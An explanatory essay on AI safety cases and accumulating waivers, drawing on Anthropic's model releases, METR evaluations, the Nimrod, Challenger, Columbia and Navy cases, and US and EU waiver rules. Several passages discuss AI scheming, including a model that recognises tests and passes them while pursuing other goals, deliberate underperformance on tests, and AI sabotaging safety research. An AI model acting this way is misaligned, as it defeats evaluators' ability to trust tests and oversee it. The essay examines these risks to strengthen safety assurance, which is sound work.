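Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. These measures can reduce the risk even if the judgement about CB-2 is wrong, provided that the safeguards hold and Anthropic vets applicants well.

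### When the independent tester also runs out of tests

An outside evaluator helps reduce bias but may also lack a hard enough test. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish a limit. METR concluded, based partly on the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

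METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2. It was uncertain but thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An auditor should record METR's conclusion, like the executives', as a judgement rather than a measurement.

Ruling out full automation may also be the wrong test. METR had pointed out in its review of the February report that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction. Anthropic's current threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of progress. In September the company wrote that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. Mowshowitz disputed its November decision that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly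 3. Anthropic announced a day after that decision that it considered the threshold met, and a judgement can change that quickly when the real speed-up is close to the threshold.

### The dispute over the 2026 rewrite

Opus 4.6 was one of the last models Anthropic released before it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The old policy implied that the company would pause if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. The new policy mostly calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control, and lets Anthropic continue without one in many circumstances.

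Holden Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, defends it. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky wanted the policy to push the company to reduce risks, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the dangers. Karnofsky thinks the new version still does this. He also thinks it helps that a Risk Report can't block a release, because its writers then have less reason to play down what they find.

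That argument is stronger than it may sound. Suppose a company would have to stop work for two years if it found that a model had crossed a threshold. Everyone who contributes to the finding would know this, including the staff who fill in a survey and the manager who follows up on awkward answers. If the company may proceed anyway, they can admit that the evidence is weak.

Defenders of the rewrite add that some of the old requirements were unachievable. The higher thresholds seemed to require security against the best-resourced governments, and Anthropic expected models with those capabilities within about two years. It could have met the requirements in that time only by pausing for a long time or severely restricting its models. Achievable targets had worked better. Many parts of the company had cooperated to make Claude resist attempts to extract weapons advice, for example, because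 the company had set that as a goal, and the problem might otherwise have been nobody's priority.

Mowshowitz thinks the new policy depends on trusting Anthropic, which promises to make a good argument, decides whether the argument is good and can change the policy whenever it likes. He found the February argument about sabotage strong, but doesn't expect Anthropic to stop believing its own arguments when he would. He also doubts the requirement would stop many releases at any company, since a developer that halted for lack of a good argument would probably have halted anyway because of the underlying danger. Many people had understood the old policy as a promise to pause, and some had made career decisions because of it.

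Karnofsky is more convincing on honest reporting, and Mowshowitz on restraint. A company that separates its findings from its decisions can describe the risk more candidly, but the description won't restrain anyone unless somebody outside the company can act on it. Reports will also be more candid only if executives use their new freedom to write "we don't know". If a company keeps the freedom to proceed but still reports every uncertain threshold as "not crossed", it has given up the old policy's restraint without becoming more candid.

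### Could any developer make the full case?

A more pessimistic argument is that no frontier developer is likely to produce a high-assurance safety case for very powerful AI, at least if such AI arrives within a few years. The developer might have to show that its chance of ever causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%. For AI that outperforms the best human experts, meeting that threshold would probably require security that can withstand the most capable governments, which no developer has.

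The company would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. If unusually good test results reduced the probability of scheming to 3%, lowering it to 0.25% would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12. The hospital could get a ratio of 20 from 299 trials of its dose check, because a faulty check would probably fail at least one. But a scheming model that recognises the tests might pass them all, so thousands of successes could leave the probability close to 3%.

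Competition makes a long pause unlikely. A relatively careful company may do more good by staying at the frontier, where it can study powerful models and help reduce the risk from others. But an overconfident company would also want to believe this, so the company's own executives are badly placed to judge whether it is true.

One reply is that earlier AI systems might speed up safety research enough to close the gap, although developers would first need to know that those systems weren't sabotaging the work. A case for a 5% risk would be easier to make than one for 0.25%, though many people would find a 5% chance of catastrophe outrageous. Governments could also force every developer to slow down together, which would remove the competitive reason for going ahead.

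If the pessimists are right, developers will release their most powerful models with large gaps in the evidence, and tests that only add detail to an unfinished safety case will rarely change a decision. Tests that could show danger clearly enough to convince rival companies and governments would be more useful, because they might make a joint pause possible.

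## What happens to real assurance as waivers accumulate?

An executive who signs a waiver can usually give a good reason for it. When a system has twenty waivers, each may still be justified, but nobody may have asked whether the system is safe enough with all twenty in force. Some systems were in roughly this condition before well-known accidents involving spacecraft, warships and military aircraft.

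### How small chances add up

Suppose the hospital allows a waiver if there is less than a 5% chance that it hides a serious fault. The director has signed twenty waivers for the drug-order system. Each has a 2% chance of hiding a fault, so every one of them passes. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one of n waivers hides a serious fault is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance for a single waiver. With p = 2% and n = 20, the answer is about 33%.

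The faults may not be independent, and without that assumption the total could be much lower or somewhat higher:

| Waivers | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 40% |
| 35 | 2% | 51% | 70% |

The total is lowest when all the faults have the same cause. If every waiver depends on the pharmacy's table of maximum doses, an error in the table causes all twenty faults, and otherwise there are none. The chance of any fault is then only 2%, but the consequences would be much worse. The total is highest when no two faults can occur together, for example because the supplier made at most one mistake and nobody knows where.

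If the hospital applied its 5% limit to the whole system, the third independent waiver would break it. To keep twenty waivers under that limit, the director would need to reduce the chance for each one to about 0.26%.

The 2% is also a guess if the waivers excuse tests that nobody ran, and a small error in it can produce a large error in the estimate for the whole system. With twenty independent waivers, a true figure of 0.5% per waiver gives a combined probability of about 10%, and a true figure of 5% gives 64%.

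The director can be 98% confident about each waiver and still justifiably be only about 67% confident that none of them hides a serious fault. The other 33% is the chance that at least one does, not the chance of an accident, because a hidden fault doesn't always hurt anyone.

The recorded assurance level can stay the same while justified confidence keeps falling. In Assurance 2.0, one significant doubt is enough to leave the top claim unsupported, so further doubts don't change the result. Similarly, the most critical American weapons software gets the same High risk rating whether one task is missing or several.

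### Why approving risks one at a time hides the total

Clemens (2000), a system safety engineer, describes how ordinary hazard analysis produces this mistake. Analysts list the hazards, rate the severity and probability of each, and reduce any risk that exceeds the limit. A manager then sees a list of individually acceptable risks. But the risks add up, and neither the analysts nor the manager has looked at the total.

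Clemens points out that safety codes have the same weakness, because they typically prescribe a guardrail for one hazard and ear protection for another. A factory can comply with every code and still be a dangerous place to work.

The sum also affects where the hospital should spend money. Preventing 0.1 injuries a year is worth the same whichever hazard causes them, though people tend to fix the biggest hazard first. If the same budget could prevent 0.1 injuries a year from the biggest hazard or 0.3 from three small ones combined, the hospital should usually fix the small ones.

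Clemens also explains how an analyst can hide an unacceptable risk by dividing it. Suppose a vehicle might lose a front wheel at speed and crash, killing the driver. The analyst could replace this hazard with a separate entry for each stud that holds the wheel on. Each entry has a mild outcome, because the other studs are designed to take the load if one fails. The fatal crash no longer appears in the analysis, which looks more thorough because it is longer.

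In a weapons programme, dividing a risk could also change who signs. A program manager who can't accept one Serious risk could accept thirty Medium ones, because the matrix rates each hazard separately. For medical devices, ISO 14971 includes a separate judgement of overall residual risk, which should catch a risk divided this way.

### When each waiver relies on the other

Adding up the risk from each waiver can badly underestimate the combined risk when safeguards back each other up. Suppose the model drafts 1,000 over-limit orders a year. The dose check misses 1 in 100 of them, and a pharmacist who reads every order misses 1 in 10 of those the check missed. If their mistakes are independent, an average of one over-limit order a year reaches a patient.

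One manager waives the pharmacist's reading because the dose check catches nearly everything. On its own, that raises the number of missed orders from 1 to 10 a year. Another manager waives the dose check, believing that a pharmacist reads every order. On its own, that would raise the number from 1 to 100. Together, the two waivers would let all 1,000 through, because each relied on the safeguard that the other removed. Adding the two separate increases to the original figure would give only 109.

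Clemens's sum doesn't work for these two waivers because their hazards aren't separate. Somebody has to read both requests together to find the real figure.

The RAF's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, had a physical version of this problem. One of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the loss to design changes that spanned two decades. Its executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints, describes three of them:

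- In about 1969, the manufacturer fitted a duct that ran very hot.
- In about 1979, the manufacturer's successor added another hot duct, connected to the first.
- In about 1989, it fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

The fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the hot ducts. A reviewer who considered only the ducts or only the refuelling might have missed that fuel could reach a surface hot enough to ignite it. The bay where the fire started had no fire suppression system.

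### A safety case with 40% of its hazards open

The manufacturer, by then called BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. It was the best chance to notice the combination. But BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot ducts was in both groups.

BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that its work on the Nimrod safety case was complete. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the Nimrod inquiry, says in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the customer signed the work off during a PowerPoint presentation "on a warm afternoon". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also signed without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable", and the inquiry considered the basis for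 that rating plainly inadequate.

The hazards in the Nimrod file were left unresolved without formal waivers, which was arguably worse, because a waiver would at least have shown the next reader that somebody had left a requirement unmet. The signatures suggested that the work was done, although the file itself showed that much of it wasn't.

The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But about twenty of those years came before the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted, and the RAF had been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s. The record also included warnings, such as fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in 2004.

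The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. This is fairly strong evidence that the gap mattered, because the hazard that killed the crew was one of those left open. The finding doesn't show how dangerous the other open hazards were, or how many aircraft flew safely with equally poor safety cases.

### When an exception becomes the new normal

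Waivers can also accumulate by moving the standard. Suppose the hospital's limit is that the dose check may miss 1% of over-limit orders. The director approves an update that misses 1.2%, because it is only slightly worse than the rule allows. The next update may again be up to a fifth worse than the one before. After ten such approvals, the check misses

1% × 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2%

of over-limit orders. Nobody would have approved a jump from 1% to 6.2%, but no individual step was larger than the first. If the hospital had compared each update with the original limit, the drift would have been obvious by the third or fourth.

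NASA's handling of the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, shows how such a sequence can look. From December 1982, NASA classed them as Criticality 1, meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. The shuttle's programme manager approved this change after written agreement from some NASA offices and a telephone call with the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the programme manager approved it without a meeting of the board that controlled the programme's requirements. The change allowed NASA staff to request a waiver of the rule that such a part must be fail-safe.

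In July 1985, engineers found that a backup O-ring from an earlier flight had eroded, which meant the main seal had failed. NASA put a launch constraint on later flights, which formally barred them from launching until someone had dealt with the problem. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, had both imposed the constraint and regularly waived it. In January 1986, a booster joint failed during Challenger's launch, and all seven astronauts died.

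By then the shuttle fleet had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed, since a vehicle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on every flight would survive 24 flights about 38% of the time.

The damaged seals were also evidence, and they suggested that the joint was unsound. Suppose erosion appears on 1% of flights if the joint is sound and 20% if it isn't, and that even with an unsound joint, 96% of flights with erosion return safely. A safe return with erosion is about 19 times as likely if the joint is unsound. A manager who counted only the safe return would become slightly more confident in the joint, when the erosion should have made them much less confident.

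The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a similar pattern preceded the breakup of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. When foam hit Columbia during its last launch, programme leaders reached the same conclusion about that strike long before any analysis had begun.

### Vaughan's account, and some objections

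The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account of Challenger, engineers and managers first treated O-ring damage as a departure from the design, then investigated it and judged it an acceptable risk. They started from that judgement when more damage appeared, so the range of damage they accepted grew without anyone deciding to gamble with the crew's lives.

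Vaughan set out to investigate misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her account of choosing the three most controversial apparent rule violations from the official investigation. She found that the actions were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". One example was NASA's use of its waiver process.

If she is right, following the rules more strictly would not have saved Challenger. The rules let a project manager waive constraints on his own project, so an auditor could have found every form in order.

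One objection to Vaughan's account is that it spreads responsibility too widely. The engineers' worries about cold weather show that the danger had not become normal to everyone, and managers had the chance to listen. The account may explain why the decision seemed reasonable inside NASA, but the decision could still have been negligent.

The label "normalised deviance" is also much easier to apply after an accident. Engineers often learn that a deviation is harmless, and a sensible organisation then changes its rule. Accepting another batch of thick cabinet doors is learning if the hospital's supplier has tested them thoroughly and found that they work, but it is normalised deviance if the only reason is that nobody complained about the last batch. Telling the two apart before an accident requires asking what evidence the organisation gathered and whether any result would have made it stop.

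### How much a count of waivers can tell you

The number of space shuttle waivers attracted a lot of attention after the Columbia accident. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that Columbia launched with 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems, twice as many as were in force for Challenger's last flight.

With that many waivers, the accumulation formula puts the chance of at least one hidden serious fault at about 81%, assuming each waiver independently has a 0.1% chance of hiding one.

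But a two-year review cut the shuttle's full list, which included less critical items, from nearly 6,000 waivers to about 500. Reviewers removed duplicates and waivers for parts that no longer flew or systems that engineers had since redesigned. A single type of problem could produce hundreds of entries. If the same clean-up removed 90% of the 1,672 critical waivers, the formula would give about 15% for the remaining 167. So most of the 81% could have come from outdated or duplicate waivers, and nobody could have known that without reading them.

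The irrelevant waivers were still a safety problem, because a manager who has to read 5,500 of them may well miss one of the 500 that matter. An independent team that reviewed the programme after an engine malfunction in 1999 had warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made the accepted risks "invisible" to managers.

The Columbia board also found that no single office or person in the programme's management was responsible for combining subsystem risks into an overall assessment. Fifteen years earlier, a committee reviewing the programme after Challenger had criticised waiver decisions as subjective. It thought NASA staff relied too much on analyses of individual parts and too little on an integrated assessment. The shuttle's managers therefore had thousands of separate approvals but no reliable estimate of the overall risk.

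### Navy ships with expired certificates

In 2017, four US Navy ships had serious accidents in the western Pacific. In two of the accidents, the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships, and a total of 17 sailors died. Investigators found that many ships based in Japan had been operating with expired training certificates.

A ship earns a certificate in each type of mission by completing exercises. Lapses were supposed to be rare, but if a certificate expired and the crew had no time to renew it, the captain could write a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan. The plan was meant to explain the risk and set out how to reduce it and how the crew would regain the certificate. Headquarters could then decide whether to use the ship.

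The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) found that the share of completed certifications among Japan-based ships had fallen from 93% in 2014 to 62% in 2016. Nearly all the ships had at least one expired certificate, and there was a plan for each lapse. But the plans had become an administrative way to acknowledge missed training, with little real assessment of the danger. Commanders relied on them too heavily and didn't recognise the combined risk.

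*Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017) is testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. It reports that by June 2017, 37% of the warfare certificates for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired, up from 7% in January 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certificates had lapsed at least five months earlier.

Each safe voyage made the arrangement look better. The Navy's reviewers wrote that good outcomes had "reinforced the rightness of trusting past decisions". Commanders kept using ships that lacked training time, partly because they had used them before without disaster.

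### Did the exceptions cause the accidents?

Accident investigators see the waivers on systems that failed but rarely count those on systems that didn't. Suppose a navy has 1,000 ships, 800 of them with waivers, and 1% of the ships in each group have an accident. Investigators would find waivers on eight of the ten ships that had accidents, even though waivers had no effect on the accident rate.

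The Navy figures have this problem. Nearly every ship based in Japan had an expired certificate, so any ship that had an accident would probably have had one. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the eleven cruisers and destroyers there had expired certificates for seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare. If accidents had struck three of the eleven at random, all three would have been among those eight about 34% of the time.

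Some details count against a simple causal link between lapsed certificates and the 2017 accidents. The Navy found that all four ships involved held current navigation certificates. The cruiser Antietam also had a current seamanship certificate when it ran aground. In *Senate Hearing 115-733*, a senator cited press reports that McCain had expired certificates in six of ten key warfare areas and Fitzgerald in all ten. Those areas may not have included navigation, so the reports don't necessarily contradict the Navy's finding.

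Other details support a connection. All four ships had surface warfare certificates that were nine to seventeen months out of date. The advanced exercises for that certificate require some teamwork between the bridge and the combat information centre, where sailors track nearby vessels. Poor teamwork between the two contributed to the accidents. The Navy's reviewers thought the lapses removed a chance to make up for weaknesses in the more basic exercises.

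A valid navigation certificate could hide a lack of evidence about the crew just as well as a plan that excused an expired one. Assessors relied heavily on checklists, and a crew could pass even if the bridge and the combat information centre failed to work together. When assessors examined Fitzgerald in February 2017, they commented on poor communication in most of the individual exercises but left the trend out of their summary.

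Heavy demand may also have caused both the expired certificates and the accidents. Cruisers and destroyers in the region spent an average of 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016, about 40% more. Crews had less time to train, were more likely to become exhausted, and spent more days at sea, where an accident could happen. The plans might have been mainly a symptom of that pressure, although they also helped commanders keep sending the ships out.

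The shuttle presents a similar difficulty, because anyone who blames the loss of Columbia on the number of waivers has to explain the safe flights that came before it. The shuttle made 87 successful flights between the loss of Challenger and the loss of Columbia. Most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated from a clean-up soon after the Challenger accident, so many of them were in force during a long run of safe flights. Those flights don't prove that the waivers were harmless.

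A high count can even be a good sign. Clemens notes that a careful analyst may list more hazards than a careless one for the same system. In October 2017, the U.S. Navy cancelled all its mitigation plans, which reduced the count to zero. The cancellation was a sensible response to a broken process, but it did not make any crew better trained.

A better test would compare accident rates among similar systems with different numbers of serious exceptions. The Columbia board's comparisons come closer to this than the accident stories. The board praised the Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, for clear requirements and minimal waivers. After the submarine Thresher was lost in 1963, the Navy limited how deep each vessel could dive until an independent check had recertified it, which reduced the danger while the evidence was missing.

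The board also reported that military launches verified by the independent Aerospace Corporation had a 2.9% probability of failure, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets, customers and budgets may also have differed, and the comparison concerns independent checking more than the number of waivers.

The evidence that accumulated exceptions caused these accidents is therefore mixed, and strongest for the Nimrod. There is better evidence that the exceptions misled decision-makers, because investigators could examine what those people had read, signed and failed to consider together. Evidence that decision-makers were misled is enough to reject a claim of high assurance, even for a system that never has an accident.

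### An AI model with six deferred tests

The same method works for an AI model that changes every month. Imagine that a developer releases six updates between January and June and defers one test each time:

| Update | Deferred test | Reason for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| January | Whether the model helps novices make a biological weapon | Filters block dangerous requests |
| February | Whether attackers can get past the filters | Staff monitor accounts for misuse |
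| March | Whether the monitoring catches misuse | The filters block most of it |
| April | Whether the model can work unsupervised for days | The previous version couldn't |
| May | Whether the model deliberately does badly on tests | Nobody has seen it do so |
| June | Whether the safeguards work in less common languages | Few people use them |

Suppose each missing test has a 3% chance of concealing a serious fault. If the six faults are independent, the chance of at least one is

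1 − 0.97^6 ≈ 17%

Without independence, it could be anywhere from 3% to 18%. But these totals apply only if all six tests are still missing in June.

A developer that runs all tests except the newly waived one on each new version makes up January's missed test in February, February's in March, and so on. Its June model lacks only the language test, and the chance of a hidden fault from a missing test is 3%. A developer that never goes back to the deferred tests is missing all six by June, and the chance is about 17%. Both developers have signed six waivers in six months, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by counting signatures. The reviewer needs to know which tests are missing for the model now in use.

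The first three reasons also depend on each other. January's waiver relies on the filters, but February's leaves the filters untested because the monitoring is in place, and March's leaves the monitoring untested because the filters are in place. If faults in the two safeguards are independent, the chance that both are faulty is 3% × 3%, or 0.09%. If both use the same classifier, one bad update could break both, and the chance could be as high as 3%, about 33 times as high. An executive who reads one request a month could easily miss these connections.

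The reason given in April could gradually weaken the standard. Suppose the developer's limit for biology is reached when a model helps novices complete 60 of 100 laboratory tasks, and the version before January helps them complete 40. Staff compare each update only with the previous one, guess that it adds no more than 4 tasks, and call the change minor. After six updates, the model could help novices complete 64 tasks, which is over the limit. Google's rule of comparing each version with the last fully assessed one would make the total change easier to see.

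By June, the developer may point out that millions of people have used the model without a known disaster. How much this helps depends on how quickly a serious fault would become known. If only one such fault in ten would cause a known incident within six months, six months without one lowers the chance of a fault from about 17% to 15%. Attackers may need more than six months to find and exploit a weakness.

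If the developer can run only one of the missing tests in July, the filter test is probably the best choice. The January and March waivers both rely on the filters, so a good result would support those two decisions and close February's gap. The developer should run the test on the July model, because a pass by February's version would be weak evidence about the current filters, which have changed five times since.

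## How can a decision to proceed without evidence be recorded honestly?

Hospitals, armed forces and AI developers sometimes have good reasons to use a system before testing is finished. An honest record of that decision has to show how much the evidence supports and who allowed the system to run anyway. The word "approved" covers both, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### Why a ban on exceptions could backfire

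Waiting can cost lives, as it might for the hospital in a flu outbreak or the air base that needs its anti-drone gun.

Some evidence about an AI system comes only from its use. Suppose an AI medical adviser has a fault that seriously harms 1 user in 10,000. The developer would need about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, far more than most trials include. A small release with close monitoring may be the only practical way to find the fault, although the first users risk being harmed by it.

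A rigid rule can also lead to misleading records. If teams must test a model's filters before releasing it, a team with a deadline could send ten easy requests and record a pass. A filter that misses 1 in 10 dangerous requests would still block all ten about 35% of the time. A blank entry would be better for the next reader, who couldn't mistake it for a test result.

These are good reasons to allow exceptions, but the hospital can accept all of them without changing the dose check's assurance level.

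### Two lines on the record

The record needs one line for the level that the evidence supports and another for the authorisation. For the dose check, it might look like this:

- **Evidence:** level 1. The design has passed review, but nobody has run the 299 trials.
- **Authorisation:** the director allows use on one ward until the end of the month, with a pharmacist reading every order.

Different people should write the two lines. An independent assessor writes the first, and only a change in the evidence can alter it. The director writes the second and can withdraw the permission at any time without changing the first line.

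Srivastava's method already keeps the evidence and the decision in separate records. But the hospital should also display the evidence level and the authorisation together, because a supplier could otherwise advertise the authorisation and omit the evidence level. "Authorised at evidence level 1 until 30 June" is short enough for a slide or a login screen.

### A model with one missing test

Take the developer that makes up each deferred test a month later. Its June model lacks only the test of whether the safeguards work in less common languages. With Srivastava's levels for safeguards, the full record could read:

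| | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Evidence** | |
| System | The June version only |
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 100 requests for help with a biological weapon get past the filters |
| Level | Level 2 in 12 common languages and level 1 in 20 others, so level 1 overall |
| Gap | Nobody has run the 299 test requests in the 20 less common languages |
| Assessed by | An assessor who doesn't answer to the product or safeguards teams |
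| **Authorisation** | |
| Decision | General release on 30 June |
| Reason | The update corrects dangerous first-aid advice in the May version |
| Interim limits | Only customers with verified identities can use the 20 languages; staff review any conversation in them that mentions a dangerous pathogen |
| Accepted by | The chief executive, for the company; no public body has accepted the risk for the public |
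| Dissent | The head of safeguards testing would switch the 20 languages off, because the language detector fails on messages that mix two languages |
| Expires | 30 July, when the 20 languages switch off automatically |
| Ends early if | 7 or more of the 299 requests get through, or staff confirm that the filters missed serious help with a weapon |

If no request gets through the filters in the test, the developer can raise the evidence to level 2. If 7 or more get through, the claim is probably false, because filters that missed exactly 1 request in 100 would let that many through only about 3% of the time. If 1 to 6 get through, the gap stays open, the permission still expires on 30 July, and the engineers need more trials.

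That middle result would be common even with good filters. Filters that miss 1 request in 200 satisfy the claim, but they would complete 299 trials without a miss only about 22% of the time. Choosing the cut-offs on 30 June stops anyone from deciding in July that nine misses are close enough.

The dissent matters because the first interim limit depends on the language detector. If customers can avoid the identity check by mixing two languages, the limit protects less than it seems to. Somebody should test the detector before the release and record the result in the evidence line. The chief executive may still disagree with the dissenter's advice, but should write down why.

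### Giving the dissenter somewhere to go

NASA had a formal process for this kind of disagreement. Its *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s* defines a dissenting opinion as a disagreement that someone considers important enough for higher management to review and specifically asks to have recorded and resolved. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* explains that the process was needed because dissent had led to changes that made missions safer, but in some notable cases had failed to reach the right decision-makers.

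The agency also separated the people who run programmes from those who uphold its technical standards. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, which dates from about 2008, describes three technical authorities outside programme management: one for engineering, one for safety and mission assurance, and one for health and medicine. If a technical authority and a programme manager disagreed, the dispute went up to the next level in each line, so the manager couldn't settle it alone.

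An AI developer could copy this by having the head of safeguards testing report to someone other than the head of products. But both reporting lines at NASA ended with the agency's Administrator, and in a company they would probably end with the chief executive, who wants the release. A serious dispute would therefore need to go to the board, preferably with the assessor present.

An empty dissent box could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to object. Listing the people who had a chance to comment would help a little, but a junior engineer worried about a promotion may still keep quiet.

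### A ceiling, and what happens on the last day

Even well-kept records can accumulate, so the developer also needs a ceiling on open gaps. If each missing test has a chance p of hiding a serious fault, and the developer will tolerate a total chance L, the largest number of independent gaps it can leave open is

n = ln(1 − L) / ln(1 − p), rounded down

With p at 3% and L at 10%, the ceiling is three. It falls to two if p is 5% and rises to ten if p is 1%. Since p is usually a guess, the ceiling is only a rough estimate. It is still useful because a developer with three open gaps must close one before opening a fourth.

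The developer should count missing tests rather than signatures, or staff will list five missing tests on one signed form. It should also bar anyone from deferring a test of a safeguard that another open waiver relies on. That rule would have stopped February's waiver of the filter test, because January's waiver still depended on the filters.

When a waiver expires, the permission should end unless someone renews it. Stopping the system can also be dangerous, for instance if a ward no longer has enough staff to write orders by hand. The record should therefore name a fallback, such as the last fully tested version, and somebody should check beforehand that it works.

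An extension should count as a new decision. The person asking for it should bring new evidence or accept tighter limits, and someone more senior should sign. The record should keep the date the gap first opened, so that readers can see that a 30-day permission renewed five times has lasted 180 days.

### Waivers in American federal agencies

American federal agencies already have a waiver system for AI, set out by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026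 to adopt them or safely stop using the AI. The rules do not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a specific system after a written risk assessment. The officer must find either that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or that it would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A reviewer can check the first finding against evidence because it is a claim about risk, but the second is about need and could be true of a system that nobody has tested.

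Several of the conditions resemble the two-line record. The chief AI officer can't delegate the decision, must recertify each waiver every year, and must reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer reports its scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB. The impact assessment also lists the results of an independent review separately from the signature of the person who accepts the risk. That person must receive the reviewer's comments before deciding.

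Small pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. Such pilots are a sensible way to collect evidence that comes only from use.

The memorandum sets no limit on waivers and no deadline for an agency to run the missing test, so an officer could recertify the same gap every year. OMB set a stronger default in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which covers the purchase of language models and lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. A list of OMB memoranda through 24 June 2026 includes no replacement for M-25-21.

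### Almost no waivers, but plenty of gaps

Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver. When they withhold the details of some systems, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still requires them to publish how many of those systems have at least one waiver and how many requirements they have waived for each, so an agency can't present several waived requirements as one.

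Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI, according to Government Executive (2026), but few reported using waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that most of the 28 agencies it asked about the April deadline didn't mention waivers, and that the Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use.

That waiver covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that finds lessons in old documents. The department wrote in the box for independent review that its chief AI officer had waived the practice and reported the waiver to OMB. This is a good entry because it can't be mistaken for a completed review. Oddly, the department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the minimum practices didn't apply to it.

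Agencies issued few waivers, but some high-impact uses still had gaps, and agencies had reclassified others. FedScoop found that NASA hadn't completed an independent review of its one high-impact use, and that the Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use didn't yet meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy moved two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system.

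These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Hiring software is a harder case. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that the government's personnel agency thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact. That view looks doubtful if a manager mostly follows the software's ranking. OMB does require agencies to publish summaries when they decide that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't, and readers need those summaries to interpret a low waiver count.

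A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 goes further. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can do this indefinitely, without an outside check by the department's privacy or civil rights staff, and without telling Congress or the public.

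Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting rules should still apply when the department waives one of OMB's minimum practices. The two-line record is poorly suited to a waived prohibition, because it would make a choice about people's rights look like a gap in evidence. An exception for a missing test can end once the test is done, but no test result would justify improper mass surveillance.

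### Temporary permission under European law

Under *Article 46* of the EU AI Act, a national authority may allow a high-risk AI system onto its market before the system has finished its conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that it meets the Act's requirements. The authority must have exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission lasts for a limited period, with no set maximum, while the assessment continues. The people responsible must finish the assessment "without undue delay".

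Unusually, the authority can grant permission under the article only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements, even though the process for showing this is incomplete. On a strict reading, this makes the article tougher than an American waiver, because it allows an unfinished procedure but never an unsafe system. But an authority that badly wants the system has a reason to conclude confidently that it complies, even with little evidence. An evidence line listing the finished and unfinished steps would let others judge that conclusion.

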